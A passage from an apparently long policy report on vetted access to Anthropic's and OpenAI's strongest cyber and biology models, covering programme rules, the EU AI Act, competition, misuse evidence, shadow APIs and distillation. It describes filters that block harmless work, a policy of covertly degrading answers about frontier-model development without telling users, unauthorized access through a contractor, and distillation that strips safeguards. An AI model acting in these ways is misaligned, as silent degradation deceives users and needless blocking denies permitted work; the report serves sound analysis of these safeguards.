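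Anthropic defends the block by citing cases where good and harmful work look alike. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, researchers isolated the part of a snake's venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere.

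The block holds researchers back because the models have become good at this work. Many medicines act by attaching to a target in the body, and drug designers look for proteins, called binders, that attach tightly. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design binders for 12 targets and sent the designs to two outside organisations for laboratory tests. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the 10–15% that Anthropic considers typical.

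On three targets, the best designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in public competitions. But for one target, a Nipah virus protein, the comparison included only rival designs aimed at the same part of the protein, and a competitor's design for another part was about as good.

A laboratory may benefit without having the strongest model. In a later binder test, Anthropic reports scores of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2, 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, and 79.1% for the older Mythos 5.1. For this kind of task at least, a researcher allowed full use of Opus 5.5 would be nearly as well off as one with Mythos.

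### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's programme for these researchers covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but loosens only the biology safeguards, so a drug company that wants to test its network with working exploits has to apply to the cybersecurity programme as well.

The programme had only its first participants on 1 September, and by November any life science researcher could apply. Anthropic gives no number of participants in either announcement, so it is clearer who may apply than who has been admitted.

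Data retention may deter some of these organisations. A drug company's prompts can contain the structure of a molecule it hasn't patented yet. Anthropic lets some customers keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2 until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are available to them, but it mentions only those in the cybersecurity programme. A drug company should ask whether it can keep zero data retention too before it uploads anything secret.

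### OpenAI's routes for biologists

OpenAI has several programmes with similar names. They differ mainly in whether the customer gets an ordinary model that answers more freely or a model trained for biology:

| Route | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
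| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations with a suitable research purpose | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
| Rosalind Discovery | Eligible organisations; US university laboratories through an academic plan | A Rosalind 5.5 model for everyday research, with stricter monitoring |
| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, with GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set |

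OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes how institutions can seek access through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and their intended use. The models then answer dual-use questions in more detail but still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some well-intentioned researchers.

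**Trusted Access for Biology Research** has an online form and published terms. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove who they are, where they work and that they are authorised to apply on the organisation's behalf. Their research must also fit the institution's mission. A cancer institute studying tumour genetics should easily meet this requirement, while a marketing agency would need to explain why it wanted to study viruses.

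The form also asks the organisation to attest to controls against its own staff:

- It has rules on misconduct and a way to report it, such as an anonymous channel.
- It reviews who has access, divides sensitive duties between people and carries out background checks where appropriate.
- It names someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the programme.

If it suspects misuse, stolen access or any breach of the terms, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

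The emphasis on insiders makes sense in biology. A thief with a stolen password would still need a laboratory, equipment and materials to make a pathogen. A dishonest employee may already have these and lack only the knowledge the model can supply. Stolen accounts still matter, but insiders deserve more attention in a biology laboratory than in a software company.

Approval covers only the research described in the application. The permitted fields are broad and include vaccines, diagnostics, genomics, public health and supervised teaching. If a laboratory approved for vaccine research later wants to study toxins, it should tell OpenAI before it starts. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version on the form's page, so someone at the laboratory needs to keep checking that page.

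OpenAI uses much the same suspension and indemnity clauses as in the cybersecurity programme, but leaves out the sentence that removes every cap on the customer's liability. This omission may protect a laboratory if OpenAI sues it for breach of contract, but it probably won't help much if an outsider is harmed, because OpenAI's standard agreement doesn't cap indemnities.

**GPT-Rosalind** is for customers who need OpenAI's most capable biology models. It launched in April for American companies, and early customers included the drug makers Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organisations worldwide could use it from 11 September. OpenAI began charging its published prices on 5 October.

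At launch, OpenAI and the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences, which it couldn't have seen in training. The model's best attempt out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier human expert scores at predicting what a sequence does, and around the 84th at designing new ones. This method somewhat overstates how well the model would do in practice, since a laboratory doesn't always know which attempt is best until it has run the experiment.

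In *Request access*, its form from the preview period, OpenAI looks for research with clear public benefit, strong governance and strict control over who can log in. It also wants a named person accountable for safety, and it checks the ID of whoever submits the form. The published criteria name no particular biosafety certificate. This helps laboratories in countries that don't issue one, but a laboratory can't tell in advance whether its paperwork is good enough. Under Wybitul's proposed scheme, which sets a certificate for each kind of knowledge, laboratories would know what they need, but those in countries that don't issue the certificate would be at a disadvantage.

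Approved organisations enter one of two tiers. Discovery is for reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes models that Discovery customers can't use. A Discovery customer must go through another review to move up. Research access doesn't automatically include GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

American university laboratories without a company-style agreement can apply through the academic plan. The head of the laboratory must apply, and the approval doesn't cover other departments. The plan doesn't include API access. A laboratory at a university in Brazil can't use this plan, though the university could apply as an organisation under a Business or Enterprise agreement.

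OpenAI limits both Rosalind tiers to internal work. Customers with API access can build tools for their own scientists but can't put the model in a product for outsiders. This is a problem for contract laboratories, which do research for drug companies. OpenAI clearly forbids them to give clients access to the model, but it is less clear about whether they may use the model themselves and send clients a report. A laboratory should get OpenAI's answer in writing before accepting payment for such work.

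Researchers without approval can still use the plug-in OpenAI offers everyone, which connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools, plus a workbench for tasks such as checking DNA sequencing data. These may be more useful than a specialised model to a scientist whose main difficulty is finding and combining published data.

### Building a high-risk product in Europe

A firm that builds on someone else's model has duties of its own under the EU AI Act. The Act treats the company that develops a general-purpose model as the provider of a model, the company that sells a product built on it as the provider of a system, and the organisation that uses the product as a deployer.

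Suppose a software firm uses an American model in a tool that decides whether people can afford a loan. Judging a person's creditworthiness is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the work divides like this:

| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, give product builders the information they need, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
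| Software firm | Manage risks, test accuracy and security, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before sale |
| Bank that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs |

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, and report serious incidents.

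The software firm can't pass its duties back to the model developer, even though the developer knows far more about the model. The Act requires a written agreement that gives the firm the information and technical access it needs, but the developer can protect its trade secrets. The firm may therefore have to prove the accuracy of a system whose most important part it can't inspect. Its best evidence will be its own tests on realistic loan applications, and it has to repeat them when the model changes.

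A bank can also take on the software firm's duties by accident. If it bought a general-purpose assistant and used it to score loan applicants, it could become the provider of a high-risk system under the Act. The same could happen to a public body that used one to decide who gets welfare benefits, or to a hospital that used one to sort emergency patients.

Most uses of gated models described so far fall outside the high-risk list. Under the Act's explanatory text, parts used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure, so a tool that scans a power company's code probably isn't high-risk. Drug discovery isn't on the list either. Gating therefore doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk, and high-risk systems can easily include ungated models.

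The duties for developers of new general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and rules on marking AI-generated content followed a year later. Anthropic signed a code of practice on such marking in July 2026 and adds an invisible watermark to text from models released after 2 August 2026. The watermark indicates that Claude probably helped write the text but contains nothing about the user, so a watermark in a security firm's report won't reveal the firm's client.

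The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A firm should confirm the current date for its own kind of product before relying on the delay.

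## Who can build on the strongest models, and who is shut out?

A large security vendor can already sell several kinds of products and services built on gated models. A start-up can't sell a product built on a gated model if its customers write their own prompts, however good its paperwork is. Most other builders fall between these two cases, and a long wait can hurt them as much as a refusal.

### Five builders

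The table applies Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules to five hypothetical builders that want to sell cybersecurity work.

| Builder | What it can obtain | Time and evidence | What it can't sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large security vendor | Red Team Access, Daybreak Red and possibly a place in OpenAI's partner programme | Credentials it probably has already; two weeks or more, then about a week for each offering at Anthropic | A chat window onto a gated model; at Anthropic, also a product that runs attacks automatically |
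| Small testing firm | The same tiers, and approval for a managed service | The same targets, but more documents if it has no accreditation | The same products, and any client work before approval |
| Start-up with a product customers can prompt | Defense Access for its own code | About two days; no way to apply for the product | Its product, on a gated model |
| Independent researcher | Defense Access and Daybreak Blue | About two days at Anthropic; photo ID, plus a hardware key for OpenAI | Break-in tests that need the higher tiers |
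| Company outside the supported countries | Perhaps finished results from an approved intermediary | No evidence gets it past OpenAI's country list; Anthropic weighs the local legal environment | Anything that runs on OpenAI's API |

The large vendor's main burden is administrative. It can probably satisfy Anthropic with a registry entry it already has, but Anthropic told Fintable in its September approval email that a team with several accounts must apply for each one. A vendor that has bought five companies might need five applications, though it can spread the cost over thousands of customers.

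A small testing firm has less room for delay. Suppose it wins a contract on 1 March that requires Red Team Access. If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm gets that access in two weeks and approval for the managed service about a week later, so it can start around 22 March, but Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews currently take longer. The firm can't use the client's access in the meantime, because Anthropic wants outside testers to apply for themselves. It should therefore apply before it has a client who needs the model.

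The start-up could replace its chat box with a few fixed buttons and apply to sell a constrained product, but that might remove the feature that distinguishes it from a large vendor's scanner. It could also try to become one of the platforms whose customers link their own verified accounts. But each customer would have to pass Anthropic's vetting, so the start-up could sell the less restricted version only to organisations that could have got access without the start-up.

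Independent researchers have the quickest route, at least for defensive work. AppSec Santa, a one-person research practice, asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that looks for the login tokens of AI coding tools, including Claude Code, but the model refused. The researcher applied to Anthropic's programme in May and was approved 3 hours and 27 minutes later. The model then provided the technical breakdown in response to a similar question. This was one case under an older, simpler programme, so it shows that a fast review was possible but not that it was typical.

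Researchers need separate approval to test clients' systems, and they may pay more than the subscription price. On Anthropic's Pro plan, Mythos is available only with usage credits, which cost extra.

A company in a country missing from OpenAI's list can't get access, whatever certificates or audits it has. An approved intermediary might sell it a finished report, if sanctions law and the intermediary's contract allow that. Otherwise the company will probably turn to an open-weight model. A Dutch company can apply to both providers, but ENISA's loss of access in June is a good reason for it to keep an alternative ready.

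### Did the providers choose the winners?

Security companies have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that they now also compete on access to models, which the AI companies control. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

Most of the organizations known to have gained early access were large. Glasswing's first group also included Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), and NATO reportedly joined in June. SecurityBrief describes the first partners as having established security processes and significant engineering resources. OpenAI's August partners included IBM, EY and PwC, though Cyber Daily also lists the specialist testing firms NCC Group and SpecterOps.

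Starting with large companies had a good security reason. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as major browsers and the Linux kernel. Giving the makers of that software early access let them patch it first. This reason is much weaker for a consultancy, whose early access mostly protects its own clients.

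The providers also had a commercial reason. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often included major enterprise customers among those they admitted. This doesn't show that anyone bought access, but it makes it hard to tell whether a provider admitted a company for its importance to security or for its importance as a customer.

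Early partners gained free credits, experience with the model and time to fix their own software. OpenAI also gives its partners engineering help and publicity. Its website now promotes products from 16 security companies, including Check Point, Okta and Zscaler. There is little public evidence on whether these advantages have won partners any customers.

Some vendors now also advertise their admission. Secure.com published *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, and *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported another vendor's acceptance. Escape, which makes software for offensive security testing, said its access was for research. A buyer could easily mistake such an announcement for approval of the vendor's product, but that approval requires a separate application.

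### When the provider is also a competitor

Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, competes with its partners' products for customers. It began using Mythos 5 on 21 August, before partners could offer the model.

In early October, Anthropic was taking applications from firms that wanted to run managed services, but makers of competing scanners could only express interest. Anthropic has since let the scanner makers apply, at least six weeks after its own product got the model.

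Pricing could be a longer-lasting problem. Anthropic charges customers only for the tokens a Claude Security scan uses, so a scan that uses $100 of tokens costs $100. A rival that runs the same scan on Mythos at list price also pays Anthropic $100, but has to charge its customer more than that to cover its programmers and support staff.

Competition lawyers call it a margin squeeze when a dominant supplier's prices leave an efficient rival no room for profit. Anthropic may not be dominant, since OpenAI and Google offer competing models. Some partners may also get discounts, and a rival can charge for things the scanner lacks, such as experts who confirm each flaw.

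OpenAI is in a similar position. It launched its own code-scanning agent, Codex Security, under the same initiative as its partner programme, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

Anthropic's safeguards have also affected people who build competing AI models. The programmer and blogger Willison drew attention to a policy in one of its system cards, under which Fable and Mythos would detect requests about developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and began showing users when it handed such requests to a weaker model. Willison wanted it to drop these refusals altogether. Anthropic may have had safety reasons for the policy, but it also slowed competitors.

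Competition authorities don't appear to have published a view on gated access. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes their current interests, which include the chip designer Arm and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models. Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Department of Justice, worries about dominant cloud companies that favour their own AI products. A scanner company could make a similar complaint about a model provider, but it would first have to show that the provider has enough market power.

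### Has access opened up?

The providers can reply that they no longer handpick customers. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) invites any security team to apply for the tier that suits its work, and the company publishes what evidence it asks for. OpenAI has taken individual applications for much longer.

The record supports this reply for defensive work. Even Anthropic's earlier programme admitted small companies and a solo researcher within weeks of launch, and individuals can now apply for Mythos.

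The reply is weaker for builders who do offensive work or sell to others. Glasswing's members skipped the review that newcomers to Anthropic's highest tier must pass. Meeting the published requirements for Red Team Access does not guarantee approval, and OpenAI still selects its partners from the firms that express interest. The providers have published more of the rules for these builders, but they still decide who gets access.

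Neither company appears to have published how many applications it has received, approved or refused, or how long reviews actually take. Anthropic's targets give only a rough idea of review times. In May, Anthropic promised on its form to answer within two business days. In early October the target was seven business days for all applicants, and now it is two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. The wait has probably grown for offensive testers, but outsiders can't tell by how much without figures for actual review times.

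Company announcements can't be used to estimate the approval rate, because approved firms have a reason to publicise their access and rejected firms usually keep quiet. If 20 vendors announce their approval, the rate could still be 90% or 10%.

### What the public filters cost everyone else

People who never apply for gated access are also affected when the public filters block harmless work. Anthropic has reported two large improvements, but neither figure measures the share of harmless requests it blocks.

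Cybersecurity interventions fell by about 60% when Fable 5.1 launched in September. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports this as a drop in the average number per Claude Code session, compared with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for a company that sells monitoring software, also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different measure because some interventions are correct.

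An average can also hide who benefits. Suppose the old filter intervened 100 times, 70 against ordinary programmers and 30 against security testers. If the new one intervenes 10 times against the programmers and still 30 times against the testers, the total falls by 60% but the testers gain nothing. A similar split is plausible because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for flaws in source code, while requests for penetration tests and exploit writing still go to a weaker model.

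The starting point also matters, because the filter Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned in July had made false alarms more common. If that filter had raised interventions by half, a 60% cut would leave them only 40% below their June level.

The second figure, August's cut of about 85% in biology hand-offs, covers all of Anthropic's products and includes justified hand-offs. It is measured against Fable 5's launch, when Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology. If the launch filter diverted 95 of every 100 biology questions, the new one would still divert about 14.

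Filters can affect work that has nothing to do with security or biology. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that stopped unrelated tasks. Mythos completed about 9% more tasks than Fable, so a company approved to use Mythos could have an advantage in ordinary programming as well.

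Such interruptions also cost the provider business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards. When OpenAI launched Astra, it warned that this model's safeguards, too, might stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. On the API, a paused task ends, so a start-up's customer could be left with a half-finished job.

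### Grants, shared credentials and appeals

Of the possible remedies, providers have adopted subsidies most readily. In August Anthropic announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, after giving $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. It planned to begin with a few large grants, so a volunteer who maintains one small library is more likely to benefit from the free scanning service it launched in October (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's Patch the Planet, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, had commitments from more than 30 projects by June, including cURL and Python, according to ITPro. Hoodline (2026) also reports a $15 million Anthropic offer to US states.

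Credits pay for the use of a model, but maintainers also need people to check the findings and write the fixes. Anthropic acknowledged in October that its partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. More money for maintainers' time might therefore help more than another round of scans. Grants also don't help the start-up, which lacks permission to sell its product.

Independent accreditation would help firms that can prove their skill but have no connection to a provider. An outside body could assess a testing firm once and issue a digitally signed statement of what the firm does and when its approval expires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each check the signature instead of asking for the same documents. Each would still decide whether to grant access and set its own security rules.

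A shared credential could expose several models at once if the accreditor makes a mistake or a thief steals the credential, so providers would need to learn quickly when the accreditor withdraws it. The assessment must also be cheap enough for a two-person firm, or it will protect established companies. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, similarly argues that when governments choose among AI models, companies put their money into compliance and public relations instead of better products.

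Competition law is another reason to keep the accreditor independent. If the three providers agreed on whom to exclude, a rejected firm could call it a boycott. A senior US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about collaborations on AI safety before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. When AI companies sought an antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown in development, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An independent accreditor with published rules, open to any provider, would be easier to defend.

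Any system will wrongly reject some people, and appeals would help them. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* describes a form that Anthropic already has for API customers who think a filter blocked a request by mistake. A firm that fails the vetting can only apply again, though it needs a prompt review by a different reviewer as much as a suspended customer does.

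Providers could also publish the number of applications, refusals and successful appeals for each tier, and the typical wait, broken down by region and firm size. Attackers would learn very little from these figures, which would show whether small and foreign applicants do worse.

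## Do the checks keep misusers out?

Few publicly known events test vetted access directly. Bloomberg reported an intrusion at Anthropic, OpenAI admitted a mistake in its verification, and Anthropic says it found no malicious use of Mythos. There is far more evidence on ordinary access, which criminals steal, resell and sometimes counterfeit. It shows strong demand for the models, but not how often vetted customers misuse them.

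### Two failures in gated programmes

In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group still had access about two weeks after the launch and had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating the report, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. This statement does not confirm the access. Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

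If Bloomberg's account is right, the group got in through a supplier and never went through Anthropic's customer vetting, so the vetting itself didn't fail. Anthropic now demands background checks and phishing-resistant sign-ins from testing firms, and its own contractors need controls at least as strict. Monitoring apparently didn't stop the group, perhaps because filters have little to flag when users avoid attacks.

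A fault in OpenAI's verification process affected individual users of Daybreak Blue. OpenAI fixed it and removed their access, then asked them to verify again and said it would review them under its current requirements. This suggests that some people had got in without a complete check, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Its notice gives no number of accounts, no dates and no finding of misuse. The harm was probably limited, because Blue did little to help produce a working attack in OpenAI's August tests.

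### No detected misuse of Mythos

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, fraud and work on weapons. The people behind them used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos.

This is mildly encouraging, but Mythos had very few users. Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June. Suppose one organisation in 10,000 misuses an ordinary model badly enough for Anthropic to notice. Among 200 similar organisations, the expected number of cases would be 0.02, so Anthropic would almost certainly have found none even if its vetting had no effect. Even if Anthropic catches every case, finding none among 200 is compatible with a true misuse rate of up to about 1.5%.

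Fable had many more users, but its record was short and had a gap during June's export order. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, so nobody can calculate a misuse rate from them.

A check of professional credentials might not have kept out the attacker in one of those cases. According to Anthropic, the attacker, suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker had a real record of useful security work, which would have strengthened an application for defensive access.

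### What shadow APIs sell

A shadow API is an unofficial service that resells access to a provider's models without documenting where that access comes from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such services in the code that researchers publish with their papers. They began with two leading AI conferences from 2024 and found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated the search until they found no new ones.

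The study covered 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer reviewed. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official APIs are restricted. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the services, and four services had shut down before the study was finished.

The researchers tested three popular services between September and December 2025. Each sold access to the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so the researchers had 24 endpoints (one model on one service) to compare with the official versions.

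In a fingerprinting test, the researchers sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the style of its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because their answers looked more like a different model's than the advertised model's. Another three matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly. When the researchers tried the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints should have failed if all had served the advertised model.

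A failed fingerprint doesn't reliably identify the substitute, though. On two services, GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet its score on a hard mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. Swapping in such a small model should have lowered the score much more. The evidence for the apparent substitute is stronger with DeepSeek's reasoning model, which on one service looked like the company's non-reasoning model and scored 39 points lower in mathematics.

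The largest failure in medicine involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Through the official API, it correctly answered 83.82% of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but it scored only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. It passed the fingerprint test on all three, so the drop doesn't show that anyone had swapped the model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model but limited how much it could reason, to save money.

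The services' prices had no clear relation to how much accuracy their customers lost. In tests with harmful requests, some endpoints gave more harmful answers than the official API and others gave less harmful ones, so the services didn't consistently make the models easier to misuse.

The study therefore shows that there is a market for resold ordinary access and that the access sold there is unreliable. It doesn't show whether access leaks from vetted tiers, because the researchers tested only ordinary models and finished before OpenAI launched its first cyber pilot in February.

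A similar study of gated models would be harder. A seller who advertises Mythos may be offering something else, so the advertisement wouldn't prove a leak. Fingerprinting the model probably wouldn't prove one either, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. The auditor would have to find out which safeguards were active.

### Stolen and resold access

Criminals also use resold access for attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine automated hacking tools, many originally built for red teams, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers reportedly used one such tool, Artex, to break into the European Commission in October.

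The NCSC doesn't say that anyone resold access to a gated tier. It found that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Strict vetting for the strongest models would have prevented few of these attacks, because finding a forgotten key or an unprotected server doesn't require a model as strong as Mythos.

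Stolen keys are a more direct threat to gated programmes because they let a thief act as an approved customer. In one case in Anthropic's September report, attackers stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic's rule that Defense Access customers replace their keys every seven days would have limited that use to a week at most, unless the thieves could also steal the new key. The case is some evidence for the tiers' security conditions rather than their identity checks.

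### Copying a model through its answers

People can also get around access checks by building a model with similar abilities. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often distill their own models, but providers forbid outsiders to do so without permission.

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported. The September report describes much larger campaigns:

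| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

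These accusations come from a competitor, and outsiders can't check the account data behind them. But if the figures are roughly right, ordinary sign-up checks did little to stop a determined company. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

All the campaigns targeted models that anyone could buy. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. That is modest evidence that restricting access helps, because thousands of fake accounts would be much harder to create in a programme that checks company registrations and limits each team to 75 users. Lightly checked programmes may be easier targets. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic named programmes for security research, education and start-ups among the common routes for creating fraudulent accounts, and tightened its checks on all of them.

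Zhipu's campaign is the best evidence on safeguards. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but gave up because Fable's filters degraded the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The filters protected Fable, but Zhipu could still get some of what it wanted from other models. Fable is open to everyone, so vetting played no part.

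Restricting access to Mythos also can't stop people from copying general reasoning skills from public models. Anthropic found that a student model trained on another model's answers can become better at dangerous tasks in biology or cybersecurity even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, as Anthropic had already warned in February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The concern may be valid even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

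### How long can a gate give defenders a lead?

Defenders lose their advantage when attackers get comparable abilities by any route. An open-weight model is the most lasting route, because its developer can't withdraw it after release.

In a hypothetical example, a vetted tester finds a flaw in hospital software one month after getting access to a gated model. The software's maker releases a patch in month three, and most hospitals install it by month five. If open models can't find the same flaw until month six, the gate has given most hospitals just enough time to install the patch. If an open model can find it in month two, attackers have three months to exploit the flaw before most hospitals are protected, and the gate has mainly let the maker start work sooner.

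The lead also depends on the task, and for easy tasks there may be none. When Anthropic examined the flaws behind June's export order, it found that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model from a family with downloadable weights, could find the same flaws as Fable. The NCSC's account also suggests that open models are good enough to exploit familiar weaknesses. For harder tasks, Zhipu's interest in American models' cyber skills suggests that it thought its own models were behind. None of this evidence measures the lead in months.

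The timing of the attacks doesn't measure the gap either. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September software makers were issuing patches at record rates and officials hadn't seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, officials had seen one. But the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with cheap models, so their success doesn't show that they had caught up with Mythos Preview, or that it gave defenders about five months from its launch in April.

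A better measure would be to run the tests that a gated model passed at launch on each new open-weight model, and record when one first passes. Testers should give the open model good hacking tools and remove its refusals, since real attackers would do both. They should also report each kind of task separately, because an open model might be a year behind at combining several flaws to take over a well-protected system but no worse at searching for exposed passwords. A provider could then gate the first skill for longer and stop blocking the second.

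### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The risk of misuse has to be weighed against the benefits of approved users' work. The largest figure for that work is the more than 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's first partners had found by June. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Until then, thieves could also steal the list of unfixed flaws.

The 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber are also discoveries. So are the weaknesses that Mythos found in classified American government systems during an official test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

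Mozilla's experience is stronger evidence of benefit. According to Fortune, it used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and patched them. But Mozilla is close to a best case because it controls the code, employs people who can repair it and can send updates straight to users. A volunteer who maintains a small software library has much less help, and a power company may have to wait months before it can safely shut down a control system to update it. The other Glasswing partners may not have fixed their flaws at the same rate.

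The record rate of patching in September is also encouraging, but it covers the whole software industry, so some patches must have been made with public models and others without AI.

Even Mozilla's result shows the value of the model more clearly than that of restricting access to it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Mozilla could have found the same 271 flaws, but attackers could have been looking for them at the same time. The benefit of restricting access is measured by how many flaws defenders fixed before attackers could find them, which is much harder to count.

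### A study that would test the checks

To judge the checks, outsiders would need the misuse rate in each tier, a comparison group, and an independent audit of who passes the vetting. The evidence above includes none of these. An independent team could produce them if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave it access to their records and agreed in advance to publish the results.

The team would calculate each tier's misuse rate from its number of active customers and confirmed cases of misuse, using the same definitions for all three providers. It would review a random sample of sessions as well as those the filters flag. Otherwise, a closely monitored tier could look worse than a neglected one simply because more of its misuse is detected. Where a provider's staff can't read the content, the customer's own reviewers could check the sessions under the team's supervision.

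Serious misuse is probably rare, so the study would need many customers. If one in 1,000 misused the model each year, a study of 1,000 customers would have a 37% chance of finding no cases in its first year. Pooling data from all three providers would reduce that chance.

The team couldn't responsibly test the checks by giving Mythos to unvetted strangers, but Anthropic's new rules of 15 December create a natural comparison. Defense Access will start to require phishing-resistant sign-ins, which Red Team Access already requires. Suppose account thefts then fall from 8 to 3 per 1,000 accounts a year in Defense Access and from 3 to 2 in Red Team Access. Defense Access would have 5 fewer thefts per 1,000 accounts, but 1 of those would probably have disappeared anyway, as in Red Team Access, so the best estimate is that the new rules prevented 4. This evidence would be weaker than a true experiment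 because the two groups differ in other ways.

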